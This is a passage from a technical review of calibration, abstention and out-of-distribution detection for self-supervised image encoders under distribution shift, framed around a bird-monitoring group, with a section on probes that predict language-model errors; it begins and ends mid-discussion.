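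This evidence is correlational. Encoders with a higher CKA tended to have a larger rise in ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, but the correlation was statistically significant in only six, and the 15 results are not independent because they all use the same encoders. Panopticon, a satellite encoder designed for images from any sensor, is a clear exception. Its representations were stable, with a CKA of 0.79, yet only about 3% of its predictions were confident errors of this kind, the lowest rate of any encoder in this analysis. Stable representations are therefore not enough to cause overconfidence.

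The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training method. Training on photographs often includes blur and colour changes, while many satellite encoders learn from images that are only cropped, flipped or masked. An experiment that varied only the pretraining images could distinguish between these explanations, but Lehmann and colleagues did not run one.

### Why abstention failed

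Badly calibrated confidence scores could still be useful if wrong answers tended to have lower scores than right ones. The group could then pass the pictures with the lowest scores to a volunteer. On clean satellite images, dropping the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank towards zero as the corruption grew, and for a few encoders, dropping those predictions slightly reduced accuracy.

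The test is a little unfair at high severities, because with an accuracy of 0.15, even a perfect ranking that dropped only wrong answers would raise accuracy to 0.167. The excess area under the risk–coverage curve is a broader measure. It compares the ranking by confidence with a perfect ranking at every level of abstention, and zero is best. The excess area rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3. It still reached 0.148 under motion blur, where average accuracy never fell below 0.47, so the failure isn't just a result of accuracy collapsing.

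Temperature scaling helps little because it largely preserves the order of the confidences. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on the representation instead. However, their own measurements show that these encoders' representations sometimes barely respond to the shift, so it remains an open question whether this would work.

### Two studies with different training

Hekler and colleagues found that ECE fell under shift in three newer networks, while Lehmann and colleagues found that it rose steeply in all 16 encoders. The difference may come from training. All the weights in Hekler's ImageNet models were trained on more than a million labelled images, and the newer models also used modern regularisation. These newer models were underconfident on clean data, so a drop in accuracy could bring accuracy closer to confidence before the models became overconfident. Lehmann's encoders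 were frozen, and the linear probes on top were trained on far fewer labelled images. Most of these probes were close to calibrated on clean data, so even a small drop in accuracy could make them overconfident.

The skin-lesion results fit this account, since ConvNeXt and BEiT lost their unusual behaviour after retraining on a small specialised dataset. Lehmann's study also included a ConvNeXt, a larger, frozen version trained by the DINOv3 method, whose ECE rose from 0.048 to 0.26 at cloud severity 3. But the studies also differ in their images and corruptions, and Lehmann's classifiers were wrong two times out of three at that severity. Neither study tests whether training is the cause, which would require comparing frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same encoder under the same shifts.

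Some broader evidence favours fine-tuning. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and places. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained encoders were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. However, the comparison does not include frozen encoders, so the bird group can't use it to decide whether to unfreeze its own.

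### Remedies that need no pictures from the new conditions

The simplest remedy Roschewitz and colleagues found for a single model is to add a few unrelated images, in their case photographs of textures, to the recalibration data. This improved calibration under shift with every recalibration method they tried, and recent methods designed specifically for shift were not necessarily better. Adding the textures usually worsened calibration on familiar data, as one would expect if their main effect is to lower the model's confidence. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend recalibrating each member before averaging, without the textures.

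A more elaborate method changes the training itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, remove fine detail from some of the training images, so that the network relies more on shape than on texture or noise. This can make it underconfident on clean images. To prevent that, each training step computes two gradients: $g_{\text{main}}$ for the classification loss and $g_{\text{cal}}$ for the calibration error on unaltered images. If they conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, the step uses

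$$g = g_{\text{main}} - \frac{g_{\text{main}}\cdot g_{\text{cal}}}{\|g_{\text{cal}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{cal}}$$

This removes the part of the main gradient that would worsen clean calibration, at least for very small steps. On tissue slides from different hospitals, it reduced a version of the calibration error by 40%. The method assumes that shifts mostly alter fine detail. That is reasonable for noise, but a soft-edged cloud or a large smear on a lens alters broad areas of the image.

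### Using unlabelled pictures from the new conditions

By December the bird group will have thousands of winter pictures, though no labels for them. Most methods that use such pictures assume covariate shift, so that a picture that looks a certain way has the same chance of showing a pigeon in either season. The group can then reuse its clean validation set and give more weight to pictures that resemble the winter ones:

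$$T^* = \arg\min_T \sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathrm{NLL}_i(T), \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_{\mathrm{dep}}(x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

Here $\mathrm{NLL}_i(T)$ is the negative log-likelihood for picture $i$ at temperature $T$. This method is called importance weighting, and if the weights are right, the weighted loss on old pictures estimates the loss on new ones. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 validation pictures are blurred, while half the winter pictures are. Each blurred picture then gets a weight of 50 and each clear one about 0.5, so the ten blurred pictures carry half the total weight. The standard formula for effective sample size gives only about 40 equally weighted pictures. If no validation picture is blurred, no choice of weights can estimate the loss on blurred pictures.

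Another method, PseudoCal, blends pairs of images to create artificial data that stand in for the new conditions. It doesn't use these weights, but it depends on how closely the blended images resemble the real shifted images.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, argue that matching the whole distribution of inputs is unnecessary. Suppose the probe gives a confidence of 0.8 to both clear and blurred pictures. It labels 90% of the clear ones correctly and 60% of the blurred ones. In summer, two thirds of these pictures are clear, so its accuracy at this confidence is 80%. In winter, two thirds are blurred, and accuracy falls to 70%. If the probe had been right 80% of the time on both kinds, the change in the mix would not have affected its accuracy.

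In general, calibration at confidence $s$ carries over to the new data exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[P(\hat{Y}=Y\mid X)\,\big|\,\hat{P}=s\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{dep}}\big[P(\hat{Y}=Y\mid X)\,\big|\,\hat{P}=s\big]$$

Each side is the average chance of a correct answer among inputs with confidence $s$. Dong and colleagues turn the difference between the two sides into a training loss. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare the two averages in each bin, and weight each difference by the share of new pictures in that bin. The classifier trains on this loss together with the ordinary classification loss, so its accuracy can change, whereas temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged.

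The tests used two collections of digits for training and a third for testing. The method had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) among methods that used no labels from the new domain in eight of nine comparisons. With house numbers as the new domain and the small network LeNet-5, it reduced ECE from 61.9% to 21.5%, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 61.3%. Changes in accuracy ranged from −1.2 to +2.1 points across the nine comparisons.

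An ECE of 21.5% is still poor. The method also has a weakness, because its condition involves the true chance of a right answer, which nobody knows for the new pictures. Dong and colleagues estimate it with an extra classification layer trained on the old labels. If that layer is itself overconfident about blurred pictures, the two averages can match while the classifier remains miscalibrated. The assumption of covariate shift may also be wrong, for example if winter pigeons look just like a summer species that has left, and nobody can detect this from unlabelled pictures alone. Labels from the new conditions work much better. When Dong and colleagues used them to train for calibration, the ECE was between 0.3% and 2.5% in all nine comparisons.

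## Obtaining uncertainty estimates from a self-supervised model

The bird group has so far used the probe's confidence as its only uncertainty estimate for each picture, and has only tried to correct it after training. It could also look for a better estimate by training several networks and comparing their predictions, or by changing how it trains the encoder. The choice depends partly on why the prediction for a picture is uncertain.

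### Ambiguous pictures and missing data

Suppose the probe gives each of two pictures a probability of 0.5 for crow and 0.5 for jackdaw. The first shows a black silhouette at dusk, and even an expert couldn't name the species. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and more labelled pictures wouldn't reduce it, because the information isn't in the photograph. The second is a sharp picture of a bathing bird, and an expert would name the species at once. Here the uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of data. None of the labelled pictures shows a bird bathing, and the probe might get it right after a few more examples.

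A single classifier gives the same output for both pictures, but several classifiers that all fit the training data may differ on one and not on the other. On the silhouette, each should give 0.5. On the bathing bird, half might be certain of crow and half of jackdaw. Let $p_m$ be the class probabilities from classifier $m$, $\bar p$ their average over $M$ classifiers, and $H(p) = -\sum_k p(k)\log p(k)$ the entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction. Then

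$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, so the last term measures disagreement. The total is about 0.69 for both pictures, but it comes entirely from the average entropy for the silhouette and entirely from disagreement for the bathing bird.

This split is only as good as the set of classifiers. If none of them was trained on bats, but all of them assign probability 1 to "crow" when given a bat, both terms are zero.

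### Why pretraining gives no class probabilities

The probabilities in SimCLR's loss measure how likely two views are to come from the same photograph, and they change with the other photographs in the batch. SimCLR, DINO and masked autoencoders don't output named classes, so the group has no class probabilities until it fits a probe.

We can't estimate a self-supervised model's uncertainty simply by comparing the representations from several encoders, because representations, unlike labels, have no right answer that every model should reach. Park, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models*, prove that encoders can disagree by any amount about a picture's representation while the best classifiers on top of them make identical predictions. For example, suppose one encoder produces $-h$ whenever another produces $h$. Reversing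 the sign of every weight in the probe gives the same class probabilities, although the two vectors point in opposite directions.

### Ten encoders or ten heads

A deep ensemble avoids this problem by comparing complete classifiers. The group would pretrain, say, ten encoders from different random starting weights and fit a probe on each. Averaging the probes' class probabilities usually raises accuracy but can't raise mean confidence, because the highest average probability is never more than the average of the highest probabilities. An ensemble of overconfident classifiers is therefore often better calibrated than its members, while an ensemble of calibrated ones tends to be underconfident.

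Vahidi and colleagues designed a cheaper alternative. They keep one encoder but replace the single projection head with $M$ heads, which they call sub-networks. Each head $m$ turns the representation into its own vector $z_m$, and the usual self-supervised loss $\ell_{\mathrm{ssl}}$ acts on the average, $\bar z$. A second loss stops the heads from all learning the same function. For picture $k$ and entry $o$ of the vector, the spread between heads is

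$$\sigma_{k,o} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(z_{k,m,o}-\bar z_{k,o}\big)^2 + \epsilon}$$

and the diversity loss and total loss are

$$\ell_{\mathrm{div}} = \sum_o \Big[\max(0,\,\alpha-\sigma_{k,o}) + \max(0,\,\alpha-\sigma'_{k,o})\Big], \qquad \ell = \ell_{\mathrm{ssl}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{div}}$$

Here $\sigma'$ is the spread for the other view of the picture, $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability, $\alpha$ is the smallest spread that incurs no penalty, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the diversity loss. With $\alpha = 0.15$, three heads that output 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have a spread of 0.10 and incur a penalty of 0.05, while heads that output 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 incur no penalty.

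The required spread is the same for every picture, familiar or not. Three heads could in principle produce it by adding fixed offsets of −0.15, 0 and 0.15, which cancel in the average. A wide spread therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is uncertain about a picture.

The main calibration tests also leave out the heads. Vahidi and colleagues remove them after pretraining, freeze the encoder and fit one ordinary probe. Any benefit must therefore come from the heads' effect on the encoder, and the finished classifier has no multiple heads whose disagreement could be measured. The table compares the results. The CIFAR rows use ten encoders or ten heads, and the genomics task is to identify a type of bacterial protein from genetic sequences.

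| Data | Measure | One encoder | Several encoders | One encoder, several heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 92.8% | 94.2% | 93.6% |
| | ECE | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| | NLL | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.193 |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 68.9% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| | ECE | 0.086 | 0.119 | 0.048 |
| | NLL | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Genomics | Accuracy | 75.9% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| | ECE | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.108 |
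| | NLL | 0.502 | 0.471 | 0.492 |

On both CIFAR datasets, the heads had the lowest ECE and the ensemble of encoders had the highest accuracy. Averaging may have made the ensemble underconfident, which would explain its poor ECE on CIFAR-100, but Vahidi and colleagues don't report whether it was overconfident or underconfident.

The calibration gain doesn't extend to the other datasets. On the genomics data, the heads raised the ECE by a little more than one standard deviation, although Vahidi and colleagues describe the result as an improvement in calibration. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.0% and NLL fell from 1.05 to 1.03, so there is little sign of a calibration gain. The ensemble of encoders did better on both measures, with an accuracy of 75.1% and an NLL of 0.98.

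Even on CIFAR-10, the source of the gain is unclear. In a separate test, using several heads only during pretraining lowered the ECE to just 0.032, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.016 in the main results. Using them only in the later classification stage lowered it to 0.021, and using them in both stages lowered it to 0.023. The bird group could add several heads to a downloaded encoder without more pretraining, though ensembles of probes gave uneven results on cloudy satellite images.

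The number of weights doesn't seem to explain the gain. A smaller encoder with 20 heads had an ECE of 0.016, with about as many weights in total as the plain ResNet-50. A plain encoder with about twice as many layers reached 0.027. But the larger encoder had a better NLL than the ResNet-50 with five heads, 0.202 against 0.221.

Temperature scaling is missing from the comparison, and the group should try it before considering new pretraining. Vahidi and colleagues did test two other low-compute methods, one that randomly switches off parts of the network and one that gives each ensemble member small adjustments to shared weights. Both were weak baselines because they interfered with contrastive training, which limited their accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 72% at most.

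The heads helped more when labels were scarce. With labels for 1% of CIFAR-10's training images (500 images), the heads lowered the ECE from 0.075 to 0.018, while an ensemble of encoders lowered it only to 0.056.

### What the extra networks cost

An ensemble of ten encoders takes ten times as much computation as a single encoder, both to pretrain and to classify each image. Vahidi and colleagues measured the computation used for pretraining on CIFAR-10.

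| Method | Weights | Memory per processor | Pretraining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder | 28 million | 9 GB | 3.6 hours |
| Ten encoders | 280 million | 90 GB | 36 hours |
| One encoder, ten heads | 68 million | 10 GB | 3.8 hours |

The heads add little computation, although together they hold about 45 million weights, nearly twice as many as the encoder. A head uses each weight once per view, whereas the encoder applies each of its filters at many positions in the image. Without the heads, classifying an image takes the same amount of computation as with an ordinary encoder. The method still requires pretraining, so it saves no computation for a group that wants to download a pretrained encoder.

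### Better calibration with almost the same detection

The same encoders can be used to test directly whether better calibration comes with better OOD detection. This table shows AUROC in per cent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the noise images consist of random pixels.

| Reference data | OOD data | One encoder | Several encoders | One encoder, several heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
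| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.79 | 91.59 | 91.87 |
| | SVHN | 95.03 | 96.68 | 97.07 |
| | Uniform noise | 96.73 | 91.64 | 99.05 |
| | Gaussian noise | 96.39 | 93.24 | 99.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.71 | 74.80 | 75.18 |
| | SVHN | 84.22 | 84.95 | 88.00 |
| | Uniform noise | 91.65 | 90.53 | 97.57 |
| | Gaussian noise | 90.00 | 89.42 | 94.10 |

On CIFAR-10, the heads cut the ECE by more than half but raised AUROC against CIFAR-100 by only 0.08 percentage points. This means the detector correctly ranked about eight more of every 10,000 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. The gains were much larger on house numbers and noise, which look very different from the reference data. The CIFAR-100 result is more relevant to a bird group worried about bats, because bats look more like the group's familiar images.

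Like temperature scaling, changing the level of the confidences can improve the ECE without changing their order, and AUROC depends only on that order. The cause of the AUROC gains is also unclear, because Vahidi and colleagues don't state which OOD score or how many heads they used to obtain them.

### Training an encoder to output a distribution

Another approach makes the network output a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. A wide distribution might then indicate high uncertainty about the picture.

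Vahidi, Schosser and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Self-Supervised Learning via Scoring Rules Minimization*, built such a method, ProSMin, on the student and teacher networks of DINO. The student produces a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each entry of its output, and training draws $r$ random vectors $z_j = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is standard normal noise. The teacher produces one vector, $z_{\mathrm{t}}$, from another view. In the version that worked best, the loss for one picture is

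$$\frac{2\lambda}{r}\sum_j \|z_j - z_{\mathrm{t}}\| \;-\; \frac{1-\lambda}{r(r-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\|z_j - z_k\|$$

The first sum pulls the student's samples towards the teacher's vector, and the second pushes them apart. With $\lambda = 1/2$ the loss is half the energy score, a proper scoring rule for distributions over vectors, so its expected value is lowest when the student's distribution matches the true one.

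ProSMin gives more weight to the spread, which breaks this guarantee. Suppose the teacher's vector is fixed, the student's distribution is centred exactly on it, and $\sigma$ is the same for every entry. The right answer is $\sigma = 0$, since nothing is uncertain. Two random samples lie on average $\sqrt 2$ times as far from each other as from the centre, so the expected loss is proportional to

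$$\sigma\,\big[\,2\lambda - \sqrt{2}\,(1-\lambda)\,\big]$$

At $\lambda = 1/2$ the bracket is positive and the loss is lowest at $\sigma = 0$. When $\lambda$ is below about 0.41, the bracket is negative and the loss keeps falling as $\sigma$ grows. The tested values of $\lambda$ ranged from roughly 0.26 to 0.40. Real training is more complicated, because the samples come from several crops of each picture, but $\sigma$ no longer has to match any real uncertainty. In a preprint of the same title, Vahidi, Schoßer and colleagues (2023) offered a proof that the modified loss was strictly proper. The published version drops that claim, calls the variant "improper", and defends it on the ground that it raises accuracy.

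On ImageNet, a probe on ProSMin had a higher accuracy than a probe on DINO (78.4% against 76.8%) and a lower ECE (0.006 against 0.015). This test does not use the part of the network that produces $\sigma$, because the researchers remove it before fitting the probe, as with the sub-networks. Here too, ECE fell by more than half but detection improved only slightly. AUROC on ImageNet-O, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet, rose from 76.0 to 77.1.

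Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, in *Enhancing out-of-distribution detection through stochastic embeddings in self-supervised learning*, use the predicted variance directly. They start from VICReg, which pulls together the vectors of two views and prevents collapse by keeping each entry varied across the batch and uncorrelated with the others. Their version draws each vector from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the network predicts. The noise makes the two views harder to match, so training would tend to shrink the variance to zero. To counter this, they add a penalty on the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution.

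With CIFAR-10 as the reference data and six other datasets to test against, the mean predicted standard deviation, which needs no labels, had an average AUROC of 0.784, close to the 0.796 from a probe's confidence. Scoring each new picture by the KL divergence between its distribution and that of one of its nearest neighbours among the training pictures raised the average to 0.858.

That average does not show the weakness that also affected the sub-networks. The neighbour score beat confidence on house numbers, by 0.972 to 0.790, but did worse on CIFAR-100, with 0.742 against 0.799. (Janiak and colleagues label CIFAR-100 "far" and house numbers "near", the reverse of the usual convention.) The average also depended on where they added the noise, at 0.858 with noise in the representation and 0.785 with noise only in the projection head's output. However, noise in the representation also lowered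 a probe's accuracy on ImageNet from 49.0% to 45.1% without improving the ECE.

### Checking whether encoders agree on the neighbours

Comparing raw vectors from different encoders is meaningless, but comparing neighbours is not. If one encoder's space is a rotated copy of another's, each picture keeps the same nearest neighbours. Park and colleagues base a reliability score on this fact. For a new picture $x$, each of $M$ encoders finds the $k$ most similar pictures in a reference set, and the score measures how far these lists overlap:

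$$\mathrm{NC}_k(x) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|N_i(x)\cap N_j(x)|}{|N_i(x)\cup N_j(x)|}$$

$N_i(x)$ is the list from encoder $i$. If two encoders each list four pictures and share three of them, their overlap is 3/5.

A theorem explains why shared neighbours should help. Suppose a reference picture lies within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ in every encoder's space. Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation, across encoders, of the predictions for that reference picture, and let $L$ limit how fast any classifier's output can change with distance. The variance of the predictions for $x$ is then at most

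$$(\sqrt 2\,L\,\epsilon + \sigma_r)^2$$

If the classifiers agree on a close neighbour of $x$, they must therefore nearly agree on $x$, though they may all be wrong. For example, a bat that every encoder places among the same crows would get a high reliability score. Park and colleagues distinguish reliability from OOD detection.

They tested the score with ten encoders per method, 5,000 reference pictures and $k = 100$. For each test picture, they compared the score with the average Brier score of simple two-class probes. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was positive in all 12 combinations of method, network and CIFAR dataset, ranging from 0.17 to 0.37. Ignoring ties, this means the score ordered 59–68% of pairs of pictures correctly. The variance of the raw representations did far worse, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.11, as expected from the argument about reversed vectors.

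The signal was weaker when the encoders were trained on a different dataset, as in the bird group's case. Correlations then ranged from 0.01 to 0.16, and the length of the representation vector sometimes did better. The score usually outperformed the alternatives even with only two encoders, so the group could try it on two downloaded ones. But the main experiments used encoders that differed only in their random seed, and encoders from different companies might place different neighbours around the same input for reasons unrelated to reliability.

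### Probes that predict a language model's errors

Language models assign probabilities to words, not to the truth of an answer. A correct answer can have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase it. For failure detection, researchers therefore use a representation, the model's hidden states, which are the vectors inside the network as it processes text. They collect answers, label each as right or wrong, and train a probe to predict the label from the hidden states.

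In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven datasets. They found that raw hidden states were hard to beat when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and that performance was already good with 128 to 256 labelled answers.

Estimating uncertainty is harder on new datasets. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them at increasing distances from their training data. They used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as one discards the least certain. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with a probe on a middle layer. Sequence probability is the probability the model assigns to its whole answer, and it requires no training.

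| Answers | Method | Probe trained on the same dataset | Trained on a mix of other datasets | Trained on one dataset from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Short | Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long | Probe | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Long | Sequence probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe beat sequence probability on familiar data but did clearly worse on new data. Almost none of the more elaborate probes beat sequence probability under shift either. On long answers, sequence probability and most of the transferred probes were no better than chance, so sequence probability isn't a general solution. The size of the probe's decline also depends partly on the marking method. When another language model judged the short answers, the probe's score fell from 0.68 to 0.45 instead of from 0.63 to 0.32.

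The direction in the hidden states that separates right from wrong answers changes between datasets. The hidden states still contain information about errors, since a new probe trained on the new dataset works. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) compared the weights of probes trained on seven datasets. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and more similar probes transferred better. Probes transferred between three sets of factual questions, but not to biology or mathematics. Training on six datasets didn't solve the problem for the seventh, and neither did any weighted sum of the six separate probes. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that its new method and a linear probe both failed in a similar way when trained on two datasets and tested on a third.

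The more encouraging results mostly involve closely related tasks. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before the model produced any words, whether its answer would be right. The probes also worked on other knowledge datasets, and did better than asking the model for its confidence. This agrees with Azizian and colleagues' finding that factual questions form a group. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a second model to read the text, so it doesn't need the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. Its probes scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on a new question-answering benchmark, but the default threshold for flagging an answer fitted the new data even worse than it fitted the old, so a user would still need some labelled answers to choose a new threshold.

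Changing how the text is produced, or which model produces it, can harm a detector as much as changing the topic. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a probe direction fitted on prepared pairs of examples had an AUROC of 0.943 on such pairs but 0.477 on text the model generated itself. In *CHORD* (2026), the performance of three types of error detector fell to near chance when they were moved between language models of about eight billion parameters.

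Some design choices make probes less fragile, though the benefit barely shows on familiar data. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments, averaged over two models, middle-layer probes scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.25 when trained on other tasks, while last-layer probes scored 0.52 and −0.05. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a related effect with probes for whether a statement is true. Early-layer probes that were almost perfect on plain statements had an AUROC near zero on negated ones, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones, while middle-layer probes worked on both. Srey and colleagues found that compact summaries, such as the probabilities of the ten likeliest words, lost less performance under shift than raw hidden states, and that more complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

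Stacey and colleagues also combined a probe with sequence probability, giving the probe less weight the further an answer's hidden states lay from the training data. On short answers from Llama, the combined method scored 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 after training on a mix of other datasets, and 0.57 under the larger shifts. It therefore kept the probe's advantage where the probe worked and relied on sequence probability elsewhere. On long answers, sequence probability was not useful, and the combined method's scores under shift were close to zero.

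## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Stacey and colleagues' combined method needs a measure of how far an answer lies from the training data. The bird group needs a similar measure for its pictures, because its probe will assign a bird species to every picture of a bat. Several formulas can compute this measure, called an OOD score, for a picture. They differ in which part of the classifier they use and in what the group has to store or label beforehand.

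### Five scores and what they need

Let $z$ be a picture's representation, and let $f_k$ and $p_k$ be the probe's logit and probability for class $k$. In the reference data, $\mu_c$ is the mean representation of class $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how representations spread around their class means. The mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ describe the same data without regard to class. In every row of the table, a higher score means a less familiar picture.

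| Score | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $1-\max_k p_k$ | a trained probe |
| Energy | $-\log\sum_k e^{f_k}$ | a trained probe |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis distance | $\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$ | labelled reference data |
| Label-free Mahalanobis distance | $(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$ | unlabelled reference data |
| Nearest neighbours | distance from $z$ to the $k$-th closest reference picture | unlabelled reference data, all stored |

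### Confidence and energy

Maximum softmax probability is another name for confidence, so this score needs no extra computation once the group has a probe. Its weakness is that the softmax uses only the differences between logits. Suppose the probe gives a picture of a pigeon logits of 8 for "pigeon" and 2 for "crow", and gives a picture of a bat logits of 4 and −2. Both pictures get a confidence of 0.998, although the bat's logits are much lower.

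Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which also depends on the level of the logits. The pigeon's energy is −8.0 and the bat's is −4.0, so the bat counts as less familiar. The two scores are related by

$$\log \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_k f_k$$

where $E(x)$ is the energy. A familiar picture tends to have a low energy and a high top logit, and these partly cancel in the confidence. Liu and colleagues show a pair of real images, one from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number, with confidences of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

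Training tends to lower the energy of familiar images. If the logits could move freely, each training step would raise the correct class's logit by the total amount it lowered the others. Two logits that start at 0 and 0 might end at 3 and −3, which takes the energy from −0.69 to −3.00. But adding the same number to every logit changes the energy without changing the loss, so the loss doesn't determine the energy's level. Ordinary classifier training doesn't guarantee that energy aligns with the probability density of the inputs, although Liu and colleagues describe it as aligned.

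In tests on a network trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score reduced the average FPR95, the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts, from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number datasets.

### Mahalanobis distance

The other scores in the table use the representation directly. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from a mean, relative to how much the reference data vary in that direction. Suppose representations have only two numbers, with a mean of zero, variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The score is then

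$$\frac{z_1^2}{4} + \frac{z_2^2}{0.25}$$

The point $(3, 0)$ scores $9/4 = 2.25$, and the point $(0, 2)$ scores $4/0.25 = 16$. The second point is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but it is four standard deviations away while the first is only one and a half. (The formula gives squared distances, as is usual for this score.)

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) writes the Mahalanobis score as a sum over the covariance matrix's eigenvectors, in which each squared deviation is divided by the variance in that direction. A deviation of a given size therefore adds most to the score in the directions where the reference pictures vary least. This can help detect a bat when the reference pictures are all of birds. If one direction corresponds to feathers, the birds will all have nearly the same value on it, and the bat will stand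 out even if its value is only slightly different. In one vision transformer that Janiak and colleagues tested, most of the detector's success came from low-variance directions, but other networks needed almost the whole range.

Small variances are also hard to estimate. If the group estimated the variance of 0.25 as 0.1, the point $(0, 2)$ would score 40 instead of 16, and ordinary birds would score too high as well. A covariance matrix for 2,048 numbers has about 2.1 million distinct entries, but the group has only a few thousand pictures. With fewer pictures than dimensions, the matrix has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a small constant $\lambda$ to every variance, so no direction gets a weight above $1/\lambda$.

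*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the class-wise version for neural networks. Its full method also alters each input slightly and combines scores from several layers, but later work mostly uses only the final representation.

Dropping the labels can hide some unfamiliar pictures. Suppose pigeons cluster around $(-3, 0)$ and crows around $(3, 0)$, each with a variance of 0.25 in both directions. A picture at $(0, 0)$ resembles neither species, and its class-wise score is $9/0.25 = 36$. But it lies on the overall mean, so its label-free score is zero, the lowest possible. An ordinary pigeon at $(-3, 0)$ has a label-free score of 0.97, so it is rated less familiar than the picture that resembles neither species.

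Another variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the label-free score from each class-wise distance, so that deviations common to all classes count for less. Janiak and colleagues found that it helped most with encoders not fine-tuned on the reference data, as in the bird group's case.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour score would flag the picture between the pigeons and the crows without using labels, because no reference picture lies close to it. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every representation to length 1 and measure the distance from the input to its $k$-th closest reference picture. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so the score depends only on the directions of the representations.

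The method makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters, whereas Mahalanobis distance treats them as bell-shaped (Gaussian). Sun and colleagues tested their network's representations and found that no class followed a Gaussian distribution. The drawback is that the detector has to store and search every reference vector, although modern software can search billions in milliseconds.

The choice of $k$ matters for a small group. With $k = 1$, a single bat included by mistake in the reference data could make every similar bat look familiar. With $k = 200$, which is more than the hundred or so pictures of any one species, even an ordinary pigeon's score would depend on its distance to other birds. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, which has thousands of training images per class, and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, which has hundreds.

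### Removing the length of the representation

Scaling representations to length 1 also improves Mahalanobis distance. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, the point $(0, 2)$ scores 16. A point in the same direction but a quarter as long, $(0, 0.5)$, scores 1. A picture can therefore score as familiar just because its representation is short.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports this effect in large image classifiers. If each class followed a Gaussian distribution in a thousand dimensions, its vectors would all have nearly the same length, close to $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu_c\|^2}$, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. In a SwinV2 network, the lengths instead varied widely within and between classes, and images with short vectors got low OOD scores whether or not they were familiar. Black or other single-colour images often produce short vectors,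 so they could be mistaken for familiar ones.

The remedy is to replace every representation by

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

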